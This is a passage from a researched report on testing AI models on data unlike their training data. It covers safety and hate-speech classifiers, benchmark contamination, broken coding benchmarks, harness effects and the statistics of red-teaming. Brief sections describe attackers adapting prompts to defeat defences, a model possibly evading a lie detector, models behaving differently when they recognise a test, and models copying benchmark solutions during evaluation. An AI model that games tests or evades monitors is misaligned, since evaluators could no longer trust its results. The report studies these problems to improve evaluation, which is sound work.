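After standard training, the models gave harmful answers 29.7% of the time in the thinly covered categories and 16.5% of the time in the others. The thinly covered categories make up 39% of the test set but only 14% of the training set. The overall rate of harmful answers is about 22% with the test set's proportions (0.39 × 29.7 + 0.61 × 16.5) and would be about 18% with the training set's (0.14 × 29.7 + 0.86 × 16.5). The change in proportions alone therefore adds only about three points, which is a smaller problem than the 29.7% rate in the thinly covered categories.

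Thin coverage may explain only part of that figure, since the rarer categories could also be harder. Kumar and colleagues' method reduced the rate in the thinly covered categories to 7.5% with the same training data. It presents the pairs roughly from easy to hard and updates the model's point of comparison between stages.

Kumar and colleagues also found that the labels in two widely used safety datasets mean different things. Each dataset marks one answer in a pair as preferred. In PKU-SafeRLHF, the preferred answer is only the safer of the two, and an AI judge rated 82.2% of the preferred answers unsafe. In HH-RLHF, people often rejected an answer because it was unhelpful, and the judge rated 87.2% of the rejected answers safe. The team kept only pairs with a safe preferred answer and an unsafe rejected one. If a developer had trained on one of the original datasets and tested on the other,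 the result would have reflected this difference in labelling as well as any failure to transfer.

### Hate speech

Hate-speech datasets have similar gaps because they tend to contain more open insults than sarcasm or coded language. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Tisha, Tabassum and colleagues (2026) trained six models on existing collections of Bangla posts and tested them on about 200 posts they had collected, mostly from Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. They measured F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, where recall is the share of hateful posts that the model flags. The best model, BanglaBERT, scored 91.4% on the existing collections, 75.3% on the new posts and 63.4% on implicit hate. A simpler model's accuracy fell from 78.0% to 51.2%.

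The drop reflects both a change of source and a change in difficulty. Tisha and colleagues deliberately gathered posts with sarcasm, cultural references and emojis, and 60 of the 130 hateful posts are implicit. About 8% of the collection consists of synthetic posts that the team wrote to add more implicit examples. Some of the loss also came from how the team handled emojis. F1 was 63% when they removed them and 75% when they translated them into words, so a developer could recover a good deal of the loss without new training data.

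F1 also depends on how common hate speech is, and 65% of the new posts are hateful. Flagging every post would give a precision of 65% and a recall of 100%, for an F1 of 79%. If the 75.3% is the F1 for the hateful class, BanglaBERT scored slightly lower than that. With only 200 posts, the difference is well within the margin of error, but 75.3% may still be a much weaker result than it looks.

Drops of this size also occur outside Bangla. A 2023 study by Antypas and Camacho-Collados trained and tested hate-speech models on several social-media datasets. According to Tisha and colleagues, it found an F1 of 0.86 within datasets and 0.63 across them. The drops are hard to compare because the datasets differ in language, in how common hate speech is and in what their labellers counted as hateful.

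### People who adapt to a detector

All these studies tested their detectors on fixed datasets, but people trying to get past a safety classifier can change what they write after seeing what it blocks. Fomin therefore warns that LODO does not measure resistance to such attackers, and that a small gap between cross-validation and LODO does not guarantee safety in use. Fomin cites Nasr and colleagues (2025), who defeated twelve recent defences by adapting their attacks to each one.

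An average over a fixed set of prompts also doesn't measure the risk from an attacker who can keep trying. A detector that catches 99% of the malicious prompts in every left-out dataset would score very well under leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) evaluation, but the attacker needs only one prompt from the remaining 1%. Measuring that risk requires testers who know how the detector responds and look for its mistakes.

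A language model could itself adapt to a lie detector. Nyoma told two models to make their lies sound natural and avoid suspicion, and residual rank still separated every lie from the honest answer to the same question. But Nyoma did not test a model trained to keep its residual rank low while lying.

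## What counts as a different test for a general-purpose model

When researchers tested X-ray networks and prompt detectors on other datasets, they knew which examples each model had trained on. Outsiders usually don't know this about general-purpose language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Developers train these models on a large part of the public web and then on further examples they choose, and they rarely disclose either collection in full. Results on ten public benchmarks may therefore all come from tests that were in the model's training data.

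Contamination is the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists the common causes, some of them accidental. Programs that copy web pages pick up a benchmark's own files, or blog posts and teaching materials that repeat its questions. Later rounds of training may use questions and answers modelled on a benchmark, and some developers add test items on purpose to raise their scores. Developers often delete training text that shares long runs of words with a known test, but this misses paraphrases and translations. *M-GATE* (2026), which introduces a benchmark of grammar and translation, says that the risk grows as a test ages, and that developers can sometimes detect contamination but can't undo it.

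Researchers have several substitutes for a dataset known to be separate from the model's training data. Each changes a different aspect of the test, so the meaning of a drop in score depends on which substitute they use.

### New versions of old tests

One substitute is to write new questions following the original test's procedure, much as Recht and colleagues built a new test set for ImageNet. If the new test is as hard as the old one, a lower score suggests that the model had partly memorised the old questions.

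Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, did this for GSM8k, a popular set of school arithmetic problems. Writers saw three GSM8k problems at a time and, without help from a language model, wrote new ones that needed a similar number of steps. From an initial 2,108 problems, the team removed those that a second person answered differently or that failed a quality review. It then removed more so that the answers would be similar in size to those in GSM8k. The remaining 1,205 problems make up GSM1k.

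The team also checked that the two sets were equally hard. People asked to pick out the one GSM1k problem in a group of five succeeded 21.8% of the time, against 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 problems from GSM1k and 4.1 from GSM8k. Two language models released before GSM8k existed, which can't have trained on it, scored about the same on both sets. Any gap in their scores would have come from a difference in difficulty.

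Accuracy was up to 8% lower on the new problems than on GSM8k. Models in the Phi and Mistral families lost accuracy at almost every size, while the strongest models of the time lost little or none. Models that were more likely to generate GSM8k's text tended to have larger drops, although the relationship was loose (a squared rank correlation of 0.36).

But contamination doesn't always inflate a score. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model with no sign of a drop, and Zhang and colleagues doubt that the company cleaned the training data for that model alone. They think it's more likely that a strong enough model learns to solve such problems whether or not it has seen them. Even Phi-2, which lost 6%, solved more than half of the new problems.

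More recent models have shown larger drops on programming tasks. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports results on MaxxBench, which Lo and Lo made by altering the requirements or starting code of 89 tasks from the DeepSWE benchmark. Some changes are as small as requiring lowercase filenames. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 75.8% of the original tasks and 62.5% of the altered ones, and Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%.

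Altering a task is a narrower test than writing a new one, because it tests whether a model follows its instructions when they resemble a task it already knows. The alterations may also have made some tasks harder. Running a model that predates DeepSWE on both versions, as the GSM1k team did with its two old models, would help separate the effect of added difficulty from that of familiarity with the original tasks.

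### Models that recite the test

A lower score on a rewritten test is indirect evidence of contamination. Researchers can also look for the test's contents in a model's output. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* describes an example from Terminal-Bench, a set of computer tasks graded by hidden tests. One task asks for a four-part harmony in the style of a Bach chorale but gives no vocal ranges. When the researchers asked Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, its list included all four ranges that the hidden tests check. Its responses to this request contained apparent hidden rules on 34 of 66 tasks, compared with 6 for its predecessor, Kimi K3. When it was only solving tasks, its output contained such rules on 9 of 63, compared with 1 for Kimi K3.

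An automatic judge produced these counts, and a model could infer some of the rules, since choral voices have conventional ranges. An earlier experiment by Schaeffer and Räuker provides stronger evidence: they edited a task file to contradict a hidden rule, and Kimi K3.1 kept applying the old rule.

The clearest evidence comes from base models, which have been trained to continue text but not to act as assistants. The researchers gave four of these models a few solved examples and a test question, then let them keep writing. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base answered the question and then wrote out the next questions in the test, in order and with their answers, although none were in its input. Across all runs, it reproduced 96.3% of the problems in HumanEval, a coding benchmark, and 80.1% of those in GSM8k. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base, the figures were 9.1% and 0.8%.

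The researchers then recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks, marking every recited item wrong. ERNIE's average fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first to last of the four. This correction is harsh, because the model might have solved many of those items anyway. A gentler correction, which can be calculated from the published figures, counts only the items ERNIE did not recite. On GSM8k, it got about 86% of those items right, compared with 91% on the whole test. But ERNIE may have trained on items it didn't recite, so the gentler figure could still be too high. Once a test has leaked this widely, nobody can calculate what the model would have scored without the leak.

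### Private and recent questions

Keeping the questions secret prevents most leaks. *M-GATE* has a public leaderboard and a few sample questions, but its test set is private. Zhang and colleagues also withheld GSM1k, promising to publish it by June 2025. Secrecy is rarely complete, because testing a company's model usually means sending the questions to that company. Zhang and colleagues believed companies typically don't train on such queries, but kept a few extra problems in reserve in case they did. A private test also makes it harder for outsiders to repeat a result or find mistakes in the questions.

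Test material released after a model's knowledge cutoff, the date its training data ends, gives similar protection without having to be kept secret. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) mentions that GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomised daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a video game released after its cutoff. This is one anecdote, and the model may have read a lot about the first Slay the Spire. The protection is also temporary, since the next model's training data may well cover the new game.

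Both methods make recall less likely, but neither is necessarily an out-of-population test, since a secret arithmetic problem is still an arithmetic problem.

### Two coding benchmarks that wore out

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming problems from 12 open-source projects. The model receives a description of each problem and the code from before the fix, and hidden tests check its solution. OpenAI released this version in 2024, after software engineers reviewed 1,699 problems and removed the faulty ones. By the time OpenAI published *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* in February 2026, it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

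OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. The most common fault was a test that accepted only one way of writing the solution, for example by requiring a function name that the problem description never mentioned. Other tests checked for features that the description left out.

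The audit suggests that the benchmark had little room left for improvement. It found about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the whole set. A model that solved every other problem would score about 84%, and the best score at the time was 80.9%. OpenAI audited only problems that a model often failed, so the audit can't show how many of the other 362 are faulty.

OpenAI also looked for contamination by having GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every problem in the benchmark. For some problems, all three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description. Gemini 3 Flash could do this when given only a problem's identification number.

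Contamination helps a model more when a benchmark's tests are faulty. One problem in SWE-bench Verified requires a new parameter called "edit_only", though its description doesn't clearly ask for one. GPT-5.2 recalled from the project's release notes that a later version had introduced the parameter, and correctly guessed that the hidden tests would check for it. An equally capable programmer who had never seen the project's later history could write working code and fail. OpenAI found evidence that models previously exposed to the problems were more likely to pass, but did not estimate how much this raised their scores. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

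OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) had described the benchmark as resistant to contamination, with tasks drawn from code that models had not yet seen. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. A review by AI agents and a researcher had found 200 of the tasks broken, and a separate review by engineers had found 249. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

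"Broken" must cover more than unsolvable tasks here, because if 200 tasks had been impossible, no model could have scored above 72.6%. Some broken tasks have tests that let incomplete solutions pass. In others, a model may guess or remember a detail that the description omits. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a LessWrong post about an independent audit of the whole set, puts the share of unsolvable tasks at 15% to 24%. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' recorded histories. Those models could find the answers during the test, so they didn't need contaminated training data.

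In the spring of 2026, a rule that asked only for a second coding benchmark could have sent developers from one faulty benchmark to another. Both take their tasks from the histories of software projects, where programmers had written the tests to check one specific change. In VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, Datacurve, the company behind DeepSWE, criticises such benchmarks on the grounds that models have already trained on the problems and often on the solutions. Yet two models lost 13 and 16 points on DeepSWE itself when Lo and Lo changed the tasks.

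### One model, two test setups

A general-purpose model takes a test through a harness, the software that shows the model each task, carries out its actions and controls how much of its earlier work it can still see. Changing the harness can alter a score as much as changing the dataset.

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions, in which a model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two sets of results for one model, published on the same day in September 2026, each from a different harness. In the Standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's features for preserving the model's private reasoning between moves and condensing long conversations. The table gives scores for each level of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the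 model thinks before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the same model and the same games, the best scores in the two settings are 62.7% and 99.9%, a difference of 37 points. Reasoning effort changes the score by up to 45 points in the Standard harness but by only about 3 in the Provider Adapter.

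Many news reports compared the 99.9% with 7.8% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the 7.8% came from the Standard harness, and admits that TNW's own coverage made the same mistake. With both models on the Standard harness, Astra's gain was 55 points rather than 92. In July, OpenAI had also raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% by changing the harness to retain the model's reasoning and condense its history.

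ARC Prize treats the Standard harness as the fair comparison between companies, and believes that a future AGI (artificial general intelligence) should be able to solve the games under those conditions. OpenAI recommends testing with the same settings as its products. The more useful score depends on the claim. Someone ranking models needs the same harness for all of them, while a safety assessor who wants to know what users could get a model to do should look at the 99.9% score. Anyone who reports a drop between two benchmarks has to use the same harness for both, because otherwise the change of harness, rather than the data, may have caused the drop.

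### Novices in a laboratory

All of these tests measure what a model can do on its own or with software. But a claim that a model could help an amateur produce a dangerous virus is about what people can do with the model, so a second set of biology questions can't test it directly. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, the participants worked alone on five laboratory tasks that together model the steps for producing a virus from its genetic sequence. One group of 76 could use the internet but not language models, while the other 77 could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off.

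Leading models had outperformed experts on biology benchmarks, but access to language models did not clearly help people in the laboratory. Three of the tasks (cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production) formed the core of the process. Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) completed all three, compared with 5 of the 76 without them (6.6%).

So few people succeeded that the trial can't rule out a sizeable effect in either direction. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62. On cell culture alone, 68.8% of the group with language models succeeded, versus 55.3% of the other group, a difference just short of statistical significance. Hong and colleagues also pooled the results in an analysis they had not planned in advance, and estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range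 of 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is therefore better evidence against a very large effect than against any effect, and it can't show what newer models would do.

The participants' records suggest why the benchmark scores were a poor guide. The models could give useful step-by-step instructions for cell culture, but for molecular cloning they often supplied wrong genetic sequences and reagents. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. The trial changed the people, the setting and the measure of success at once, so it can't show which change mattered most, but it comes much closer to the situation the safety claim describes.

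### Rare harms and the number of trials

Safety reports often cite a different kind of result, in which testers sent a model many harmful requests and it never gave a harmful answer. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, sets three conditions for treating this as evidence about the model in use:

- There are enough trials to tell an acceptable model from a riskier one.
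- The test requests represent those that the model will receive in use.
- Good behaviour on the test carries over to rewordings and new kinds of attack.

Testing on another dataset can help with the last two conditions. Whether the first is met depends on how rare the harm is. Let p be the rate of harmful answers if the model's risk is elevated, and rp the rate if its risk is acceptable, where r is between 0 and 1. If n independent requests produce no harmful answer, the odds that the risk is elevated change by a factor of

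Λ₀ = [(1 − p) / (1 − rp)]ⁿ.

To bring that factor down to a chosen value τ, testers need

n ≥ ln τ / ln[(1 − p) / (1 − rp)] ≈ −ln τ / [p(1 − r)].

Suppose that an elevated rate is 1% and an acceptable one is 0.5%. Each clean answer multiplies the odds that the model has the elevated rate by 0.99/0.995, or about 0.995, so 138 clean answers halve them. Someone who initially thought the two rates equally likely would now put the chance of the elevated rate at 33%. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If the rates are instead 0.1% and 0.05%, clean answers to all 520 multiply the odds only by 0.77, and the same person would go from 50% to about 44%. A model with the elevated rate would answer all 520 cleanly 59% of the time.

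The table gives the number of clean answers needed when the acceptable rate is half the elevated one.

| Reduction in the odds of elevated risk | Elevated rate 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| By a factor of 2 | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 |
| By a factor of 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| By a factor of 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

These figures depend on how far apart the two rates are. If the acceptable rate were 0.01% instead of 0.05%, halving the odds would take 770 clean answers instead of 1,386.

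Adding datasets makes up for a shortage of trials only if it adds enough of them. Ten datasets of 100 requests each provide only 1,000 trials. At a harm rate of 0.1%, a clean result on all ten would multiply the odds by about 0.61, a reduction of less than half.

Similar requests also provide less information than the same number of independent ones. Benchmark makers often write many versions of the same request, and a model that refuses one will probably refuse the others. A standard correction divides the number of requests by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of each group of similar requests and ρ is the correlation between results within a group. With groups of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, 520 requests provide about as much information as 153 independent ones. Kaur treats this correction as an approximation, but a dataset with new kinds of request would clearly add more information than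 another batch of paraphrases.

Even a very large test can't show how a model handles kinds of request that the test leaves out. Kaur found that prompts in two safety benchmarks resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled real users' queries. But those queries came from ordinary use, so the comparison can't show how well the benchmarks represent deliberate attacks.

Testers can also get more evidence from fewer trials by adapting their requests to the model's answers. In Kaur's invented example, such a campaign would succeed against 90% of models with elevated risk and 10% of acceptable ones. One failed campaign would then cut the odds that the model has elevated risk to a ninth of what they were. With a fixed benchmark and a harm rate of 0.1%, the same reduction would take about 4,400 clean answers. But if the campaign succeeded against 85% of acceptable models,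 its failure would cut the odds by only a third. Testers therefore need to know how often their method succeeds against both kinds of model, and the rate for acceptable models is especially hard to measure.

A model that recognises a test may behave differently than it does in ordinary use, so even a large, varied test can give misleading results. Another test set doesn't fix this, because the model may recognise that one too.

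### What a benchmark measures

Even a fresh and sufficiently large test may not measure the ability it is named for. Construct validity, a term from psychological testing, is the extent to which a score supports claims about that ability. For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53.4% of the articles presenting these benchmarks gave evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Most defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, such as those of "harmlessness".

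Benchmarks with different names can also contain the same questions. Bean and colleagues found that 42.6% of the benchmarks they reviewed reused data from earlier ones. They recommend writing new questions where possible and otherwise reporting results on the old and new versions together. New questions can still share a weakness with old ones. AIME, a mathematics contest, bans calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic manageable. A model could do well on AIME and on another contest with the same rule, but fail on similar problems with larger numbers.

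*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) uses mathematical reasoning to illustrate when several benchmarks can support a claim about one ability. Models that do well on one test of mathematical reasoning should tend to do well on the others, and these scores should be less closely related to scores on tests of other abilities. Coding benchmarks taken from the same projects may agree because they all reward a model for remembering public code, so agreement alone isn't enough. A developer who wants to show that a model can program would learn more from a single set of tasks where memory doesn't help than from several such benchmarks.

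## What a reporting rule must specify, and what present rules ask

The effect of a reporting requirement depends on details that its drafters have to settle in advance. If a journal or conference only told authors to "report results on at least one other dataset", they could comply by testing on a dataset that shares images with the training set, or by testing on five datasets and publishing only the best result. Either way, readers could learn almost nothing. The main research guidelines leave many of these details to the authors, and many authors don't follow the guidelines closely.

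### What counts as another dataset

Under METRICS, a scoring tool for studies that make predictions from measurements of medical images, a study earns no point for external testing if its test patients come from the same institutions as its training patients. *Item #27*, a page of METRICS guidance, gives the example of three hospitals that supply 400, 300 and 200 patients. Researchers pool all 900, draw 720 at random for training and test on the other 180. This is still a same-source test because every hospital supplied both training and test patients. A single-hospital study also earns no point if it trains on patients from 2017 to 2020, tests on those from 2021 and labels the result "external validation".

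Pooling can change the score a lot. Zech and colleagues trained a pneumonia network on data from two hospitals, and it scored much higher on pooled patients from both than on patients in Indiana.

Tests on later patients from the same hospital are harder to classify. They can show that a model has gone out of date, but not how well it works with other scanners or other doctors' labels. Whittle, Legha and colleagues count them as external in *Reporting of external validation studies needs improvement* (August 2026). They found external validation in 89 of 287 studies of cancer prediction models, or 31%. Of those 89, 32 had split one collection by time or place. Without those 32, the share would fall to 20%. Some of the splits by place would probably satisfy METRICS, so the share under METRICS would lie between 20% and 31%.

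A rule could avoid the argument over the word "external" by having authors state whether the datasets differ in institution, period, equipment, population or labelling method. If a language model's training data is undisclosed, authors can't show that any public dataset is separate from it. They would have to offer other evidence, such as the date the questions were written.

### Duplicates and shared sources

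Two datasets with different names can contain the same images. Kutlusan and Li found this in a standard benchmark for programs that outline polyps in colonoscopy images. All 60 images in one of its datasets, CVC-T, also appear, pixel for pixel, in another, CVC-ColonDB.

The usual check would have missed the overlap. It looks for files with the same hash, a short code computed from a file's contents, but saving an image in another format changes its hash, and none of the 60 files was identical to its counterpart. The overlap also affects the results. The adapted model's average Dice score (a measure of overlap with the expert's outline, from 0 to 1) was 0.87 on CVC-T, 0.77 on CVC-ColonDB and 0.70 on a third collection. The average of the three is 0.78, but it falls to 0.73 without the repeated images.

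A reporting rule should make authors name the method they used to check for duplicates, because a check can miss nearly all of them. Kutlusan and Li checked the 647 images in their breast ultrasound training collection with a perceptual hash, which depends on how a picture looks rather than on its file. They found 98 groups of near-duplicates, containing 212 images in total, and only one of those groups contained identical files. They kept one image from each group and removed the other 114. The number removed depends on how similar two pictures must be to count as duplicates, and it ranged from 89 to 137 across the settings they tried. They compared the polyp training images with the test images only by file hash, so they can't rule out re-saved copies there.

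Two datasets can also contain different images from the same source. Qi and colleagues warn that two collections of AI-generated faces may share generators, in which case a cross-dataset test is weak evidence of how a detector performs on unseen generators. They did not measure the overlap. The collections have no generator in common by name, but one includes Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1 and the other includes SDXL, a later model in the same family. Qi and colleagues' own detector scored 93% when trained on the second collection and tested on the first. When trained on one generator at a time within the first collection, it averaged only about 78% on the others. The two scores aren't quite comparable, because a detector trained on a whole collection has seen many more generators, but a reader still needs the list of generators to judge what the 93% means.

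### Matching labels

A detector may find an object but be marked wrong because the new dataset uses a different name for it. Chakraborty, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Cross-Dataset Object Detection Generalization under Domain Specificity*, tried to separate this problem from differences in the images. They trained the same type of detector on each of four datasets, two of everyday scenes and two of driving scenes, and tested each detector on all four. They measured mean average precision, which requires the right label and a well-placed box around the object.

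They scored each detector on other collections in two ways. The strict method used only the classes whose names appear in both collections. The lenient method replaced each predicted label with the test collection's label closest in meaning, as measured by CLIP's text encoder, if the two were similar enough. Averaged over their published tables, the detectors scored 0.319 on their own collections, 0.125 on others under strict scoring and 0.148 under lenient scoring. Matching labels by meaning recovered about an eighth of the loss.

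Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that visual differences dominate in the hardest cases. That is plausible, but renaming labels can't correct every disagreement between labellers. If one team draws a single box around a cyclist and bicycle and another draws two, the boxes won't match even after the labels are renamed. The size of the loss is also approximate, because the own-collection scores cover all the classes in each collection, while the strict scores cover only the shared ones.

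The study also shows why every result should state which dataset the researchers trained on and which they tested on. The table's headings put the training collections in the columns, but the text treats the rows as the training collections. For two driving collections, Cityscapes and BDD100K, the score is 0.275 in one direction and 0.025 in the other, and a reader can't be sure which is which. (The averages above are the same either way.)

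### Resetting the threshold

One of Rafferty and Rajan's X-ray networks flagged almost every patient at a new hospital. Researchers can often fix this problem by choosing a new threshold on labelled patients from that hospital. The new score then measures the model together with a local adjustment, which is reasonable if every buyer will make the same adjustment. The score is misleading for a hospital that installs the model as delivered.

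It is worse to choose the threshold using the same patients on whom the published score is based, because the threshold then fits the peculiarities of those patients. A rule can address both problems by requiring researchers to report the score before and after any adjustment, state how many local cases they used to make it, and exclude those cases from the test. At present, readers often can't tell what the researchers did. Only 22 of the 89 external validations in the cancer review explained how the researchers had calculated the model's predictions on the new data.

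### One average or every result

In a hypothetical example, a developer tests a model on five outside datasets and gets AUCs of 0.91, 0.88, 0.85, 0.72 and 0.64, which average 0.80. Another model that scored 0.80 on all five would have the same average but would be much less risky for a hospital to use.

The average also looks more certain than it is. If each dataset had 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative cases, the chance in drawing those cases would give the average a margin of error of about 0.01, and a developer might report 0.79 to 0.81. That range describes these five datasets only. A claim about datasets in general has to allow for having sampled only five of them:

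mean ± t · s / √k = 0.80 ± 2.78 · 0.115 / √5 = 0.80 ± 0.14.

Here k is the number of datasets, s is the standard deviation of their scores, and t is the multiplier for a 95% interval with so few observations. The interval runs from about 0.66 to 0.94. A million more cases in each dataset would hardly narrow it, because the uncertainty comes from the differences between datasets. Twenty datasets with the same spread would narrow it to between 0.75 and 0.85.

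A hospital that is thinking of buying the model wants to know what it would score there, which is less certain still. The interval for one further dataset is

0.80 ± 2.78 · 0.115 · √(1 + 1/5) = 0.80 ± 0.35,

or anything from slightly below chance to perfect. Both formulas assume that the five datasets resemble a random draw from the places where people might use the model, and that the scores roughly follow a bell curve. Neither assumption is safe with five convenient datasets, so the real uncertainty is probably greater. The single figure of 0.80 conceals all of this, while anyone who has the five scores can work it out.

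Some researchers have tried to build the spread into one number. Zhang, Ding and Liu (2025), in *Beyond ImageNet*, propose xScore for comparing small image-recognition networks. For each dataset they rescale the accuracies so that the worst network gets 0 and the best gets 1. A network's score is then

xScore = mean of its rescaled accuracies − 0.5 · their variance.

They trained eleven networks from scratch on each of seven datasets, so the study doesn't measure transfer between datasets, but the score would have the same weaknesses if it did. Two of the networks, MobileOne and TinyNet, have almost equal xScores of 0.504 and 0.491. TinyNet came second of the eleven on CIFAR-100 but last on dog breeds, with 29.6%, and last on skin lesions. MobileOne scored 46.7% on dog breeds and came third on skin lesions, so the choice between the two would matter a great deal to someone building a skin-lesion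 app.

Rescaling also gives a point different weight on different datasets. The best and worst networks were 3.2 points apart on CIFAR-10 and 34.2 points apart on dog breeds, so one point on CIFAR-10 counts as much as nearly eleven on dog breeds. Adding one very bad network would also change the xScores of all the others, unless everyone keeps using the original best and worst scores to set the scale.

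### Who picks the datasets, and when

If the developer in the invented example published only the best three results, the average would rise to 0.88, with a 95% interval of 0.81 to 0.95. That interval excludes the true average over all five datasets, 0.80. Nothing in the article would be false, and it would report more outside datasets than most medical papers do.

Authors can rule this out by publicly naming the datasets before they test and then reporting every one. Chekroud and colleagues registered the design of their schizophrenia study this way, but the practice is rare. Of the 89 external validations in the cancer review, two were registered and one had an accessible protocol. A stricter rule would have someone else choose the datasets once the developer can no longer change the model.

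Timing also matters because developers may be tempted to choose settings using the outside data. Kutlusan and Li chose all their settings on data from the training source, and repeatedly found that other settings worked better on outside images. Choosing the settings that work best on the outside images may produce a better model, but it makes those images part of the model's development, so the developers need another dataset to test it.

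### When no second dataset exists

Some tasks have no second dataset to test on. Even for breast cancer, one of the most heavily studied diseases, Kutlusan and Li could find only two independent public collections of breast ultrasound images with outlined lesions. A rule with no exceptions would exclude the first paper on a rare disease or a neglected language, and such papers often come from teams with little money.

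An exception for authors who say "no other dataset was available" would be too easy to claim. Authors could instead say where they looked for other datasets and why they rejected the ones they found. They could also leave one hospital or city out of training and test on it. And they could narrow the claim, so that a title reads "detecting pneumonia on X-rays from two American hospitals" rather than "detecting pneumonia". Narrowing the claim requires no further experiments and helps readers who see only the title.

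### What the guidelines ask

A rule can oblige authors to test on outside data, oblige them to disclose whether they did, or merely advise them to think about it. The main guidelines for research papers do the second or the third. (Laws and product regulators impose separate duties on companies that sell AI systems.)

*TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) lists 27 items that authors should report about any medical prediction model, whether it uses machine learning or older statistical methods. Collins and colleagues settled the list through two rounds of surveys, with 170 and 200 respondents, and a final meeting. They state that it does not prescribe how to develop or evaluate a model. Two of them, Ben Van Calster and Richard Riley, argued elsewhere that tests should match the intended setting and be repeated, and the guideline reflects that view. It avoids the word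 "validation" and describes good test data as representative of the people on whom doctors will use the model.

*Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)* (Tejani, Klontzas and Gatti, 2024) comes closer to a cross-dataset requirement. One of its 44 items is testing on external data, and authors who haven't done any should "note and justify this limitation". Authors may answer "no" or "not applicable" to any item, preferably with an explanation.

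NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, requires a checklist with every paper. For 2026, the organisers reject papers without it before review. The requirements on content are much looser. Authors should make claims that reflect how far their results will generalise, and discuss the limits of their work, "e.g., if the approach was only tested on a few datasets". Answering "no" to a question is generally not a reason for rejection, and NeurIPS also tells reviewers this.

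| Guideline | Covers | Must authors test on outside data? | Must they disclose whether they did? |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRIPOD+AI | Medical prediction models | No | Indirectly, by describing where the training and test data came from |
| CLAIM 2024 | AI for medical images | No | Yes, and they should justify not having done so |
| METRICS | Predictions from measurements of medical images | No, but the study loses points | Scorers check the origin of the data |
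| NeurIPS 2026 | Machine-learning papers | No | They should consider it when discussing limits |

TRIPOD+AI and CLAIM also deal with some of the choices described above.

| Choice | TRIPOD+AI | CLAIM 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as outside data | Defines internal validation only | A completely external dataset, such as one from another institution |
| Who picks it | Authors, who explain why they used the data and say whether a protocol exists | Authors, who describe how well the data fit the intended use |
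| Different labels | Identify differences in how the two datasets define the outcome | Explain differences in labelling and how the authors handled them |
| Duplicates | No person in both training and test data | Images of one patient should generally stay on one side of the split |
| Reset thresholds | Describe any recalibration and report the performance afterwards | No separate item |
| Every result | Report differences between sites such as hospitals, if examined | Report performance on all datasets |
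| No second dataset | Discuss limits on generalisability | Note and justify the lack of external testing |

The words "if examined" weaken TRIPOD+AI considerably. Authors who tested a model at five hospitals but looked only at the pooled score would not have to report differences between the hospitals. Collins and colleagues refer authors to a companion guideline, TRIPOD-Cluster, but only if their analysis accounted for the separate sites. Their shorter checklist for abstracts includes performance with confidence intervals but not results at each site. An abstract could therefore report 0.80, with a very narrow interval, for a model like the one in the invented example.

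Neither guideline explains how to look for duplicates. Keeping each patient on one side of the split is sound advice for a hospital's own records, but public collections often lack reliable patient identifiers. Neither guideline forbids authors from picking the datasets after seeing the results, although both cover the study protocol, which would at least let a reader check whether they did.

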